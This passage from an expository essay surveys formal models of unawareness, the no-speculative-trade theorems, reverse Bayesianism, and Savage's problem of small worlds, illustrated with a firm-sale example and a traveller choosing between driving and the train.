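| 4 | 4 | {1}, {4}, {2, 3} |

The agent is aware of an event if the event is a union of sets in the last column, the same condition that identified the events with a counterpart in a coarsened model. At state 1 the agent is unaware of {2}, because {2} splits {2, 3, 4}. It doesn't know {2}, and it doesn't know that it doesn't know {2}, because it considers state 2 possible and would know {2} there. The event "the agent is unaware of {2}" is {1, 3, 4}. At state 1 the agent doesn't know this event and is unaware of it, because {1, 3, 4} also splits {2, 3, 4}. So all the conditions hold at state 1. But at state 3 the agent considers only state 3 possible, so it knows that it is unaware of {2}. This violates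 KU-introspection, so the 1998 proof, which requires *KU*(*E*) to contain no states, doesn't apply.

States like state 3 arise in general, not just in this example. If an agent is unaware of an event, AU-reflection and plausibility imply that it doesn't know that it doesn't know that it is unaware of the event. Models usually represent an agent not knowing a claim by including a state where the claim is false. Here that would be a state where the agent knows that it is unaware of the event, which KU-introspection rules out.

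A single space can therefore accommodate unawareness, but some of its members, such as a state in which the owner knows that he has never thought of innovations, are not ways things might be. Fritz and Lederman don't claim that they are. They hold that a subjective state needs no interpretation beyond its role in describing the agent's mind at real states. That is a fair defence of the formalism, but it means that the set *S* is not an outcome space in the ordinary sense.

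The model does have the attractive feature that at state 1 the agent knows it is unaware of something, though there is no particular event it knows it is unaware of. It has this knowledge because it is unaware of something at all four states. People are often in this position. In an example Schipper takes from Joseph Halpern and Leandro Rêgo, a family doctor refers a patient to a specialist because she believes the specialist knows of diseases she has never heard of.

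Fritz and Lederman also prove an impossibility result of their own, whose assumptions need to hold at only one state. Suppose that anyone aware of "not *p*" is aware of *p*, and that anyone aware of "*p* and *q*" is aware of both *p* and *q*. An agent aware of some event *E* is then aware of *S*, the set of all states, because *E* is the same event as "*E* and *S*". Since *S* is the negation of the empty event, the agent is also aware of the empty event. The empty event is the same as "the empty event and *F*" for any event *F*, so the agent is aware of every event.

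Fritz and Lederman respond by giving up the assumption that someone aware of a conjunction is aware of its parts, at least for some kinds of awareness. They distinguish attending to something, having the concepts to think of it, and being able to process a sentence about it. The assumption may hold for sentences that somebody has to process, but it is much less likely to hold for events. The event "lawsuit", for example, contains the same worlds as "lawsuit, and either a lawsuit or an innovation". Under the assumption, the owner would have to be aware of "either a lawsuit or an innovation" merely because he has thought about lawsuits. Fritz and Lederman are also unsure about the plausibility assumption, since a person can know that there are more than four stars without attending to the matter.

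### The firm in four spaces

Economists have mostly taken the other route and given up the single space. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, replaced it with a family of spaces that differ in what their worlds describe. For the firm there are four:

| Space | Worlds |
|---|---|
| Lawsuit and innovation | lawsuit only; neither; both; innovation only |
| Lawsuit | lawsuit; no lawsuit |
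| Innovation | innovation; no innovation |
| Bare | the firm |

The space at the top of the table is the richest, and the bare space is the poorest. The lawsuit space and the innovation space are not comparable, because each describes something the other leaves out. A projection is a coarsening from a richer space onto a poorer one. The world "both" projects to "lawsuit" in the lawsuit space, to "innovation" in the innovation space and to "the firm" in the bare space. The projections must be consistent, so that erasing the innovation and then the lawsuit gives the same world as erasing both at once.

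An event now consists of a set of worlds in one space and all the worlds in richer spaces that project into that set. "There is a lawsuit" consists of "lawsuit" in the lawsuit space and "lawsuit only" and "both" in the richest space. Its negation consists of "no lawsuit", "neither" and "innovation only". "There is a lawsuit or there isn't" therefore covers six of the nine worlds. In the other three, the two worlds of the innovation space and the bare world, the question of a lawsuit doesn't arise, and neither the event nor its negation obtains. "There is an innovation or there isn't" also covers six worlds, but a different six, so the two tautologies, which are the same event in a single space, are now distinct events.

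As before, each agent has a set of possible worlds at each world, but this set may now lie in a poorer space. At all four worlds of the richest space, the owner's set is the whole lawsuit space and the buyer's is the whole innovation space. An agent knows an event if the agent's set lies inside the event, and is aware of an event if the set lies in a space rich enough to express it. So the owner is aware of the lawsuit but doesn't know whether there will be one, and he is unaware of the innovation. He considers both worlds of the lawsuit space possible, and at each of them the buyer's set contains only the bare world, so he knows that the buyer is unaware of the lawsuit. By the same reasoning in the innovation space, the buyer knows that the owner is unaware of the innovation.

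Possibility sets must satisfy five conditions so that the spaces fit together. An agent's set at a world lies within a single space, which is no richer than the world's own. The set contains the actual world's projection to that space, so the agent never rules out the truth. The agent's set is the same at every world in the set, which makes the agent as good at introspection as one with a partition. At a projection of a world, the agent must not have any knowledge or awareness that it lacks at the original world, and it must keep whatever knowledge the poorer space can still express.

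All four conditions of the 1998 theorem hold in this structure, yet the owner is unaware of the innovation. The proof fails at its equals sign, where it treats the negation of *KU*(*E*) as the set of all worlds. The owner never knows that he is unaware of the innovation, so *KU*(*E*) is empty, as KU-introspection requires. But it is an empty event in the vocabulary of innovations, so its negation contains only the six worlds where innovations can be expressed, while necessitation applies to the set of all nine. The owner's possibility set lies in the lawsuit space, outside these six worlds, so he doesn't know the negation and no contradiction follows.

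Modica and Rustichini had already built a model with several subjective spaces in 1999, but it had only one agent. Schipper explains why adding a second is awkward. If the owner thinks in the lawsuit space, the possibility set of any buyer he thinks about must also lie in that space, so he has to regard her as aware of lawsuits. Heifetz and colleagues avoid this by allowing the buyer's possibility set, as the owner imagines it, to lie in a poorer space that leaves out lawsuits.

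### Awareness sets

In Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern's framework, which uses a single set of states and lists of sentences, event-sufficiency fails instead. An agent knows a sentence implicitly if it is true at all the states the agent considers possible, and explicitly if it is also on the agent's list. In the firm example, the owner's list at each of the four worlds contains every sentence about lawsuits and none that mentions innovation, and the buyer's list is the reverse. The owner knows explicitly that there is a lawsuit or there isn't, but only implicitly that there is an innovation or there isn't, although the two sentences are true at the same states.

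The owner is unaware of the innovation at all four states, so he implicitly knows that he is unaware of it. Schipper finds such implicit knowledge hard to interpret, and compares it to Isaac Newton claiming to know the theory of relativity while unaware of it. Implicit knowledge also isn't simply what the agent would know after becoming aware, because becoming aware of something might change the agent's mind about other things.

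In return, a list of sentences can represent many kinds of limitation. It can distinguish an agent that grasps "*p* and *q*" from one that grasps "*q* and *p*". Schipper suggests this might help model people who read search results from the top and stop early. Fagin and Halpern also had in mind agents that lack the time or memory to compute whether a sentence is true.

Halpern and Rêgo proved in 2008 that the two approaches are equivalent under three conditions. The agents' information must form a partition. An agent must be aware of a sentence exactly when it is aware of every elementary proposition in it, so an owner who is aware of the proposition that there will be a lawsuit is also aware of any longer sentence built only from that proposition. And agents must know what they are aware of. Under these conditions, every structure of either kind has a counterpart of the other kind. The same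 sentences about facts, explicit knowledge and awareness are true at corresponding worlds, provided the world's vocabulary can express them.

The translation from lists to spaces copies the whole set of states for every possible vocabulary. The firm has two elementary propositions and so four vocabularies, which gives sixteen worlds instead of the nine in the table. Some of them are redundant. The space for the empty vocabulary, for example, now has four worlds that this vocabulary can't distinguish. The translation from spaces to lists turns the nine worlds into the states of one set, with a list of sentences for each agent at each state. So the choice between one set of worlds and several makes no difference to what the agents know or are aware of. But an agent's own view is easier to read off the Heifetz structure, which already contains it as a part.

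### The richest space

In the firm example, neither the owner nor the buyer has the richest space, so it is not an outcome space they share, even though each agent's space is a coarsening of it. The owner has only the lawsuit space and the bare space, and the buyer has only the innovation space and the bare space. The only space they share is the bare one, which contains a single world and so leaves nothing to be uncertain about.

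The agents' states of mind also don't guarantee that a richest space exists. Heifetz and colleagues build one into their definition by requiring that any collection of spaces has a least rich space above them all. This is a natural requirement for a modeller, since someone who can describe lawsuits and innovations can usually describe a firm that has both. But the resulting space is the modeller's, and the modeller could create a richer one by adding fire to the vocabulary. With *n* yes-or-no contingencies, the structure has 3ⁿ worlds across all its spaces, or 59,049 for ten contingencies, because each contingency is either true, false or absent at each world.

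Both agents could come to share the richest space if each learned of both contingencies. In this framework, if every agent is aware of an event, each is also aware of the others' awareness of it, and so on without end. Being aware of another's awareness only means being able to consider it, so the owner might have thought of the innovation and still give no credence to the buyer having thought of it. *Unawareness of Theorems*, which also uses several spaces, has a well-defined notion of a common state space, so a theory of this kind can distinguish what agents share from what the modeller has supplied.

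### Trade at $100

Schipper asked whether the firm's owner would sell at $100 a share. Answering this requires probabilities as well as possibility sets. If each of the modeller's four worlds has probability ¼, adding up over fibres gives probability ½ to each of the two worlds in the lawsuit space, and likewise in the innovation space. The agents' beliefs match these figures. The owner then expects a share to be worth $90 and the buyer expects $110, so both strictly prefer to trade at $100. The average value over all four worlds is $100, so the modeller doesn't expect either of them to profit.

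In standard models, a theorem of Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey rules out such a trade. Suppose the agents' beliefs come from a common prior, meaning that they all derive from one probability distribution and differ only because the agents have received different information. If it is also common certainty that both are willing to trade (both are certain of it, both are certain that both are certain, and so on), then both must be indifferent. The owner and the buyer meet these conditions but aren't indifferent. Each thinks that the other values the firm at exactly $100, and is therefore willing to trade but has nothing to gain by it.

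The example depends on the price, as a comparison with $95 and $105 shows:

| Price | Owner | Buyer | What the owner expects of the buyer | What the buyer expects of the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $95 | wants to sell | wants to buy | wants to buy | refuses to sell |
| $100 | wants to sell | wants to buy | indifferent | indifferent |
| $105 | wants to sell | wants to buy | refuses to buy | wants to sell |

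Both want to trade at all three prices, but only at $100 does each expect the other to agree. A tax of $1 a share on the buyer is enough to change that. The owner believes the firm is worth $100 to the buyer, so he would expect her to refuse to pay $101.

In 2013, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper published a general theorem for finite unawareness type spaces, which are structures like the one above with probabilities in place of possibility sets. If the agents have a non-degenerate common prior (roughly, one that gives no agent's state of mind probability zero), it cannot be common certainty that they all strictly prefer to trade. Meier and Schipper later extended the theorem to infinite spaces.

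Schipper concludes that arbitrarily small transaction costs rule out speculation under unawareness. This is right if "speculation" means trade in which each party is certain that the other wants to trade, but the theorem doesn't rule out a sale of the shares. With the tax, the buyer still pays $101 for something she values at $110, and the owner still receives $100 for something he values at $90. If a broker collected their answers in sealed envelopes, both would say yes, and each would be surprised that the other had agreed.

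Taken literally, the phrase "common prior" suggests that everybody was once aware of all four worlds and that the owner later lost the idea of an innovation. Schipper therefore treats the prior as something we derive from the agents' present beliefs. In standard models, the absence of speculative trade implies that there is a common prior, but Heifetz, Meier and Schipper found a counterexample with agents who are unaware of some possibilities.

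Fritz and Lederman obtain speculative trade in a single space, by a different mechanism. Alice and Bob start with equal probabilities over five states and choose between a sure payoff of 4 and a gamble that pays 1, 5, 7, 5 and 1 in states 1 to 5. Bob learns nothing, expects 3.8 from the gamble and prefers the sure payoff. Alice recognises each of the middle three states when it occurs, and the gamble pays at least 5 in those states. In state 1 she considers states 1, 2 and 3 possible and expects 13/3, or about 4.3. In state 5 she considers states 3, 4 and 5 possible and expects the same amount. So she always prefers the gamble. But if she reflected in state 1 that she would have recognised states 2 and 3, she would realise that the gamble would pay 1. Like Watson, she fails to draw a conclusion from what she did not observe. The owner makes no such mistake, and his trade results only from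 what he and the buyer have not conceived of.

### How probabilities change when awareness grows

If the owner reads about the innovation in a newspaper, his model has to change in a way that conditionalisation, the ordinary rule for learning, doesn't cover. Under this rule, an agent that learns *A* sets its new probability for *B* to its old probability of *B* given *A*. This can rule out worlds in a fixed space but cannot add new ones.

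Karni and Vierø's *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013) proposes that in such cases the ratios between the probabilities of events in the old space stay the same. It derives this rule from conditions on an agent's preferences before and after its awareness grows. Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* examines the rule with the example of a cinema that shows one foreign film each evening. Suppose you think tonight's film is a thriller with probability 0.6 and a comedy with probability 0.4, and it then occurs to you that it might be a drama. If you give "drama" a probability of 0.1, the remaining 0.9 divides in the old proportions, so "thriller" gets 0.54 and "comedy" gets 0.36. The name "reverse Bayesianism" fits because this step is conditionalisation in reverse. If you later learned that the film wasn't a drama, conditionalising would return you to 0.6 and 0.4. Neither the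 rule nor your old probabilities determine the 0.1.

Steele and Stefánsson call this kind of growth expansion, since it adds a possibility that is incompatible with all the old ones. They contrast it with refinement, which splits old possibilities. Suppose you think the film is twice as likely to be in German as in French, and then realise that the language might be easy or hard to follow. The German and French possibilities each split in two, and the rule requires the two German possibilities together to remain twice as likely as the two French ones together. You can divide each total between its two possibilities however you like. Your old model is a subset of the new one after an expansion, and a coarsening of it after a refinement.

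The owner's case could be either, and the rule gives different results for the two. Say that he used to give "lawsuit" and "no lawsuit" ½ each. On learning about the innovation, he judges that a novel use for the product might well infringe somebody's patent, and arrives at these probabilities:

| World | New probability |
|---|---|
| Lawsuit only | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.3 |
| Neither | 0.4 |
| Innovation only | 0.1 |

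If his old worlds have each split in two, he has followed the rule, because the two worlds with a lawsuit still have a total probability of ½. If his old worlds were "lawsuit only" and "neither", and the other two are additions, he has broken it, because the ratio between the probabilities of the old worlds has changed from 1:1 to 1:2. The two readings agree only when he treats the innovation as independent of the lawsuit. On the splitting reading, the rule also lets him value a share at anything from $90 to $110, because his valuation is now 90 + 20*q* dollars, where *q* is the probability he gives to the innovation.

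Steele and Stefánsson's formulation of the rule covers only pairs of incompatible "basic" propositions, which contain no "not", "and" or "or", so it doesn't constrain the owner at all. They restrict the rule because, if it applied to "thriller" and "not a thriller", the probability of a thriller could never change when awareness grew, and all the probability of dramas would have to come from comedies. But which propositions are basic depends on the agent's vocabulary. Somebody whose language had a single simple word for "not a thriller" would have to move from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.6 for thrillers, 0.3 for comedies and 0.1 for dramas. Steele and Stefánsson accept this dependence because they think an agent's basic propositions define its state of awareness.

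They argue mainly that reverse Bayesianism is not a general requirement of rationality, and they give counterexamples. Suppose, in the cinema example, that you think tonight's film is equally likely to be in French or German. You also know that a friend who speaks both languages badly saw it and followed every word. Before you have thought of how difficult a film's language might be, this fact seems to have no bearing on which language it is. Then you think of difficulty, and judge that nine in ten of the cinema's French films are easy to follow but only one in ten of its German films are. If your friend could have followed only an easy film, French is now nine times as likely as German. It seems entirely reasonable to abandon the old ratio of 1:1.

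A defender of the rule can divide this change into two steps and apply the rule only to the first. First you split the old possibilities and keep the ratio at 1:1, and then you conditionalise on the film's being easy to follow, which changes the ratio to 9:1. A defender can also restrict the rule to certain models. Steele and Stefánsson grant that the arguments for the rule are arguably sound within the models its supporters devised them for. In Karni and Vierø's model, for instance, the states an agent adds by expansion are by nature inconsistent with all the old ones.

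Steele and Stefánsson deny that what the agent believed before can be cleanly separated from what it has just learned, as the two-step defence requires. They hold that growing awareness replaces the old space of possibilities with an entirely new one, and changes how the agent understands even the propositions it already had. In the cinema case, you knew about your friend all along, but the bearing of that knowledge on the film's language changed. You may never have actually been evenly split between French and German after thinking of difficulty but before taking your friend into account.

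## Decisions in a small model and in a larger one

The firm's owner values a share at $90 and would sell at $95, but its average value over the modeller's four worlds is $100. By the modeller's figures, he would lose $5 on each share sold at $95 because his model leaves out the innovation. Leaving out a detail that doesn't affect the share's value, such as the colour of the office carpet, would cost him nothing. Decision theorists call the general difficulty the problem of small worlds. As Garrabrant and colleagues explain, the option an agent ranks highest in a small model is not guaranteed to rank highest in a larger one.

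### States, acts and consequences

The problem goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, a book that first appeared in 1954. What Savage calls a "world" is a whole outcome space, and his "states" are the members of it. A state describes everything relevant to the person's decision. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person, and an act assigns one to each state. In his best-known example, you have five good eggs in a bowl and have to decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten:

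| Act | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs lost |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, extra washing-up | five-egg omelet, extra washing-up |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg lost | five-egg omelet |

Savage proves that if a person's preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms, the person chooses as if they assigned a probability to each state and a utility to each consequence, then picked the act with the highest expected utility.

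Savage allows for uncertainty about whether one rotten egg would spoil the whole omelet by splitting each of the two states in two, which gives four. If a spoiled omelet would lead to a further decision about breakfast, he replaces the act with a plan, such as "break it into the bowl, and have toast if that goes wrong". Carrying these refinements to the limit would leave a person with a single decision, about how to live, in a "grand world" whose states settle every consequence of every plan. Savage calls it utterly ridiculous to expect anyone to do this, since people can't plan even a picnic that way. In practice, they isolate small decisions and treat each one as if it were the whole decision.

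A small world in this sense is a coarsening of a larger one. Savage says explicitly that it neglects distinctions between states but doesn't leave out any states. If you care only about the one brown egg in a dozen, your small world has two states, "good" and "rotten". A world that describes all twelve eggs has 4,096 states, and each state of the small world groups together 2,048 of them.

A consequence that is certain in a small world can also be uncertain in a larger one. Savage's Jones can buy a sedan, buy a convertible or keep his thousand dollars, and in the small world each choice has one certain consequence. In the grand world, how much he would enjoy the convertible depends on whether he gets a long vacation somewhere warm, and he would regret buying either car if illness in the family left him short of money. "Owning the convertible", a consequence in the small world, is therefore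 an act in the grand world, where it leads to different results in different states. The same applies to the omelet. *Rationality, Decisions and Large Worlds* (Drechsler 2012) repeats an example from the statistician Glenn Shafer, in which a guest can taste whether eggs are more than 36 hours old. "Six-egg omelet" then leads to a superb or an ordinary omelet, depending on how fresh the eggs are.

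### Driving or taking the train

Treating an uncertain result as a certain one can reverse a choice. Suppose a traveller thinks rain and dry weather equally likely. Driving is worth 10 to her if it is dry and 0 if it rains, and the train is worth 4 either way. Driving then has an expected value of 5, so she drives. But when she wrote down 10, she was picturing a clear road. If she separates clear roads from traffic jams, her model looks like this:

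| World | Probability | Driving | Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.5 | 0 | 4 |
| Dry, clear road | 0.3 | 10 | 4 |
| Dry, traffic jam | 0.2 | −5 | 4 |

Driving is now worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 2, and she should take the train.

The small model had the right probabilities for rain and dry weather, but it wrongly gave "dry" the value of only one of the two worlds in its fibre. The correct value is the probability-weighted average over the fibre: (0.3 × 10 − 0.2 × 5) / 0.5 = 4. With 4 in place of 10, the small model also gives driving a value of 2. But calculating this average requires the probabilities and values of the finer worlds, which only the larger model contains. A traveller with a long record of dry-day drives could estimate the average without distinguishing the jams, though the record wouldn't help her on a new route.

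A wrong value doesn't always lead to a wrong choice. The traveller's value for the train is accurate, and driving is better than the train as long as "dry" is worth more than 8. With the same values for clear roads and jams, driving is better if fewer than 2 in 15 dry days have a jam. In the example, 6 in 15 do, so the train is better.

### Right values and wrong probabilities

Savage sets two conditions for a small world to agree with the grand world. Each small-world event should have the same probability as the set of grand-world states it stands for, and each small-world consequence should have a utility equal to its expected utility as a grand-world act. He calls a small world that satisfies his axioms a pseudo-microcosm, and a microcosm if it also meets both conditions.

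Savage proves that every pseudo-microcosm meets the condition on utilities, but he assumes that the person ranks small-world acts by their expected values in the grand world. The theorem is therefore consistent with the driving example, where the utility was wrong. The traveller who writes 10 for "dry" has forgotten about jams, so the theorem's assumption doesn't hold for that traveller.

Probabilities can go wrong even for a person whose preferences reflect everything, because Savage infers them from the bets a person prefers. Suppose Jones thinks it an even chance that he will get his warm vacation. A convertible is worth 8 to him if he does and 2 if he doesn't, and winning nothing is worth 0. A ticket that pays a convertible if he gets the vacation is worth ½ × 8 = 4, and a ticket that pays one if he doesn't is worth ½ × 2 = 1. Somebody who observed only these preferences, and took "a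 convertible" to be a prize of fixed value, would conclude that Jones gives the vacation a probability of 0.8. (Savage's axioms also require states that one can divide without end, which a series of coin tosses could supply.)

In general, let *g* and *h* be two prizes, of which *h* has the higher expected value. If *P* is the grand-world probability, the probability that the small world gives to an event *B* is

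*Q*(*B*) = *P*(*B*) × E(*h* − *g* | *B*) / E(*h* − *g*),

where E is the expected value in the grand world. For Jones, this is ½ × 8 / 5 = 0.8. The two probabilities agree if the average advantage of *h* over *g* is the same given *B* as it is overall.

Jones's distorted probability of 0.8 does no harm while convertibles are the only prize, because multiplying it by the convertible's average value of 5 gives the correct value of the first ticket, 4. It would do harm if he used it to decide whether to pay a deposit on a hotel. If he could also win money, which is worth the same to him with or without the vacation, he would be indifferent about which event to bet on for money, but not for a convertible. These preferences would at least reveal the problem, because they break Savage's axiom that the event a person prefers to bet on must not depend on the prize. A small world with both prizes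 therefore isn't even a pseudo-microcosm.

Savage is confident that the two probabilities agree in some cases, such as a lottery, where the numbers drawn from a drum have no bearing on what a car is worth to somebody, apart from the lottery's rules. But he admits he can't find a test that avoids taking the grand world "much too seriously". He thinks the danger of being fooled by a pseudo-microcosm is remote, but still considers the lack of such a test a reason for caution.

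### Refining the problem

According to Garrabrant and colleagues, the philosopher James Joyce approaches the problem of small worlds by studying how an agent refines a decision problem. The traveller can discover her mistake without the grand world, by using a model slightly finer than her first to calculate the average she had guessed.

Another refinement could still change her choice. Suppose she remembers that the train drivers may strike. The probability is 0.3, and a strike would leave her stranded at the station, which is worth −4. The train is then worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 4 = 1.6. If a strike wouldn't affect the roads, driving is still worth 2, so she should drive after all. At some point she has to stop refining her model and judge that further distinctions are unlikely to matter, but that judgement can't cover possibilities she has never thought of.

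In certain cases, the neglected distinctions provably don't matter. Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, divide the facts and choices that affect a person into those she has considered and those she hasn't. Suppose her total utility has the form

*U* = *u* + *v* + *kuv*,

where *u* depends only on what she has considered, *v* depends only on what she hasn't, and *k* is a constant for which 1 + *ku* and 1 + *kv* are always positive. Suppose also that the events she has considered are probabilistically independent of the rest. Then her best choice in the small world is part of the best plan in the large one.

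If *k* is zero, the unconsidered part adds the same amount to every option she is comparing, so it can't change their order. Otherwise, 1 + *kU* equals (1 + *ku*)(1 + *kv*). Independence lets us average the two factors separately, so the unconsidered part multiplies every option's average by the same positive number, which can't change the order either. Grant and Quiggin's example is someone whose gains from the two parts are sums of money that add up, and whose attitude to a given gamble doesn't depend on her wealth.

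The traveller's problem doesn't have this form. A jam makes her 15 worse off if she drives in the dry and doesn't affect her if she takes the train, so the effect of the event she neglected depends on her choice. But she can't notice this unless she thinks of jams. An observer with a larger model can use Grant and Quiggin's conditions to show that a small one is adequate, but somebody who has only the small model has to assume that the conditions hold.

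If the conditions continue to hold as a person becomes aware of more possibilities, she will also still approve of her old decisions when she reconsiders them with those possibilities in mind, setting aside any information she learned later.

### Whether the theory holds outside small worlds

In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, the economist Ken Binmore (2017) thinks that Savage's theory, now usually called Bayesian decision theory, is valid only in small worlds. He accuses modern Bayesians of treating it as the rational way to choose in every situation. Euclid's geometry gives the correct angles for a triangle in a field, but not for one that covers a large part of the earth's surface. Binmore believes that Savage restricted his theory to avoid this kind of mistake.

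Binmore's argument depends on where consistent preferences come from. Savage's axioms require only that a person's decisions be consistent with each other, and people's first judgements often aren't. Savage himself gave inconsistent answers to a puzzle about gambles, now known as the Allais paradox, and then revised them. Binmore thinks that a person has to do this for everything she might learn, asking what she would then believe and correcting her judgements until they agree. In *Making decisions in large worlds*, a world is small if a person can always consider the possibilities before she acts, and large if she can't consider some of them until they arise.

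In a small world, the person has already worked out what each piece of news would mean, so when it arrives she only has to conditionalise. In a large world, something may happen whose implications she never explored. Binmore argues that she would be foolish not to think again, and that she might then reasonably change her mind about almost anything, including which of two events is more likely. He cites the credit crunch of 2007–2008. In a large world, the person's model may already have included a possible world where the event happens, and she may have lacked only the time or ability to think it through.

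Binmore and Savage seem to differ over how small a small world has to be. Binmore says that a game is a small world almost by definition. But Savage says that nobody can completely plan a picnic or a game of chess, even after reducing the states and acts as far as is reasonable. The rules of chess specify every possible position, so nothing in the game is unforeseeable in principle, but no player can examine all the positions in advance. A model may therefore be small in the sense that the agent knows its whole structure, and still be far too large for the agent to work through.

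A Bayesian can reply that every practical theory of choice relies on small worlds. Savage says that almost any theory of personal decision he knows of can be realistic only if some of the decisions people isolate resemble the grand decision in miniature. Grant and Quiggin add that a formal analysis is so demanding that in practice it covers only a few propositions, while a rule of thumb may take loose account of many more. Abandoning expected utility would not help the traveller if she still compared the same two options and forgot the same jam. The reply shows that Bayesians are not alone in neglecting distinctions, but it gives no reason to trust any particular small world.

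Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, gives up the idea that Savage's theory has general authority. He regards small worlds as frameworks people construct. In his view, an expected-utility analysis is an argument that compares a decision to a gambler's in a pure game of chance. The comparison is not always convincing, and sometimes another argument is better. Drechsler identifies three ways a decision can fail to fit a small world. The agent may be unable to settle on one set of probabilities, some states may leave an act's consequence open, or the list of states may be incomplete.

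### States as functions from actions to consequences

Savage's remedy for a state that leaves a consequence open was to split it. Karni (2017), in *States of nature and the nature of states*, advocates a construction, developed by several decision theorists since 1970, that makes all such splits at the start. It takes a set *A* of basic actions and a set *C* of consequences, and defines a state as a function that assigns a consequence to every action. The state space, written *C*ᴬ, is the set of all these functions. If the traveller cares only about arriving on time, her two actions and two consequences give four states:

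| State | If she drives | If she takes the train |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | on time | on time |
| 2 | on time | late |
| 3 | late | on time |
| 4 | late | late |

The states are mutually exclusive, and each determines the result of every action. Background conditions such as rain, jams and strikes matter only through their effects on these results, so Karni treats two conditions as one state if they lead to the same consequence for every action. The constructed space is therefore a coarsening of whatever larger space describes the background.

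No one can ever fully observe the true state. If the traveller drives and arrives late, she learns only that the true state is 3 or 4. Karni gives the example of a patient who has surgery at one hospital and can't find out how the same surgery would have gone at another.

Some of the functions may describe impossibilities. In Karni's version of the omelet problem, you can inspect the sixth egg in the bowl, inspect it in the saucer, or not inspect it. This gives four states, and in two of them you would find the same egg good in one dish and rotten in the other. If you believe inspection is infallible, you rule these two out and are left with Savage's "good" and "rotten". The beliefs of the person deciding, not an observer's, determine which states remain.

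In this construction, a new action refines the state space and a new consequence expands it. If the traveller discovers a bus, each old state splits in two, giving 2³ = 8 states. If she discovers that she might be stranded overnight, there are three consequences and 3² = 9 states, of which five are new. Karni points out that neither kind of discovery splits only some of the states. The traveller split only one state when she divided "dry" by traffic but not "rain", so she would have to divide both to fit the construction.

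### The regress

Savage's theory requires an agent to have preferences over every function from states to consequences, even those no one could carry out. The traveller's four states and two consequences give 2⁴ = 16 of these functions, which Savage calls acts. Two are driving and taking the train. The other fourteen include arriving on time whatever happens, and arriving on time only if the car and the train would both have been late.

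Suppose we add the fourteen to her options and rebuild the states. Each state must assign a consequence to each of the sixteen acts, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 states. The number of functions from these states to the two consequences is 2 raised to the power 65,536, a number with almost 20,000 digits. Adding those functions as options requires still more states. The process never ends, because with at least two consequences there are always more functions from states to consequences than there are states. This is also true of infinite sets, by Cantor's theorem.

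One can stop the regress by denying that the fourteen acts are independent options. Each is only a list of results in the four original states, so anyone who knows the original state knows what all sixteen acts would lead to. Only four of the 65,536 new states agree with those lists, and they correspond to the original four. Adding a new means of transport, such as a helicopter, does split the states, because whether it would arrive on time doesn't follow from what the car and the train would do.

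Karni treats an imaginary act in this harmless way when he discusses a case that the economist Robert Aumann put to Savage in 1971. A man's wife needs a dangerous operation, and he thinks she has an even chance of surviving it. He can bet $100 on her survival or on a coin toss. He considers the two events equally likely but prefers to bet on her survival, because the money would mean little to him without her. His preference doesn't reflect his beliefs, for the same reason that Jones's didn't.

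To separate the man's beliefs from his feelings about money, Savage was willing to imagine that the wife "dies medically" and is nevertheless restored to her husband in good health. Karni instead imagines a treatment, not yet invented, that is certain to save her. Since the treatment has only one possible result, adding it creates no new states. The husband can imagine choosing the treatment together with a bet on how the operation would have gone, and he should then be indifferent between that bet and the coin. But if the treatment replaces the operation, nobody can settle the bet. Karni accepts that his method relies on preferences between hypothetical choices, which departs from the principle of inferring beliefs from actual ones.

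### The grand world as a common outcome space

Savage considered adopting a single "grand world" large enough for every purpose. His main objection was that any description of it is vague, and he suspected that removing the vagueness would make the world less than universal. He says he writes about the grand world "tongue in cheek", and Drechsler reports that Shafer called it an outrageous fiction.

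Building states from actions and consequences makes Savage's suspicion more precise. Once somebody has listed the actions and consequences, *C*ᴬ is a definite set, which one could call the grand world for that list. But the counting argument shows that no list can contain, as an independent action, every function from the resulting states to the consequences. A grand world is therefore always relative to a list, and a longer list gives a larger one.

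Different agents also start with different lists of consequences and actions. Savage suggests that one might call consequences "states of the person", so Jones's grand world has to specify how things turn out for Jones, and his neighbour's has to do the same for the neighbour. Even where two agents care about the same results, their actions may differ. If one traveller can drive or take the train, and another can take the train or the bus, each has a model with four states. Provided that they mean the same by "on time", a space with all three means of transport has eight states and refines both models. Adding a third traveller with a bicycle would increase the shared space to sixteen states. Each group has a space that covers its members' lists, but this doesn't give us one space that covers every possible agent.

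Judging a small model doesn't require such a space. The model with jams was enough to show that the traveller had overvalued driving, and the model with a strike that she had overvalued the train. Her value of 4 for "dry" is correct relative to the model with jams, though a further distinction, say between short and long jams, might change it. Two agents who both distinguish jams from clear roads can agree that 10 was the wrong value for "dry", even if their models have little else in common. Someone who wanted to avoid a finest level could start from events instead of states, as the theory of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker does. Savage remarks that defining a small world by its events would be more general.

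## Translating between two models of the same environment

Two travellers who both distinguish traffic jams from clear roads can compare their models state by state. Comparison is harder when two agents expect the same observations but explain them differently. For example, Alice and Bob hear somebody call out a series of "heads" and "tails". Alice thinks the person is tossing a coin with a fixed bias (its probability of heads), and at the start she considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. Bob thinks the person is drawing balls from an urn that starts with one "heads" ball and one "tails" ball. After each draw, the person puts the ball back and adds a new one of the same kind.

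Alice's and Bob's models assign the same probability to every possible series of results, however long. After *h* heads and *t* tails, both give heads a probability of (*h* + 1)/(*h* + *t* + 2) on the next toss. This is ½ on the first toss, and ⅔ on the second if the first came up heads. But each of Alice's worlds includes a bias, and each of Bob's includes an urn whose contents change.

### Quine's rivals and Davidson's coordinates

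The philosopher Quine (1975) discussed the underdetermination thesis in *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*. According to Johannesson (2022), in *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis*, the thesis is roughly that every scientific theory has a rival that fits the same observations, contradicts it, and is not just a rewording of it. Quine left open whether this is true.

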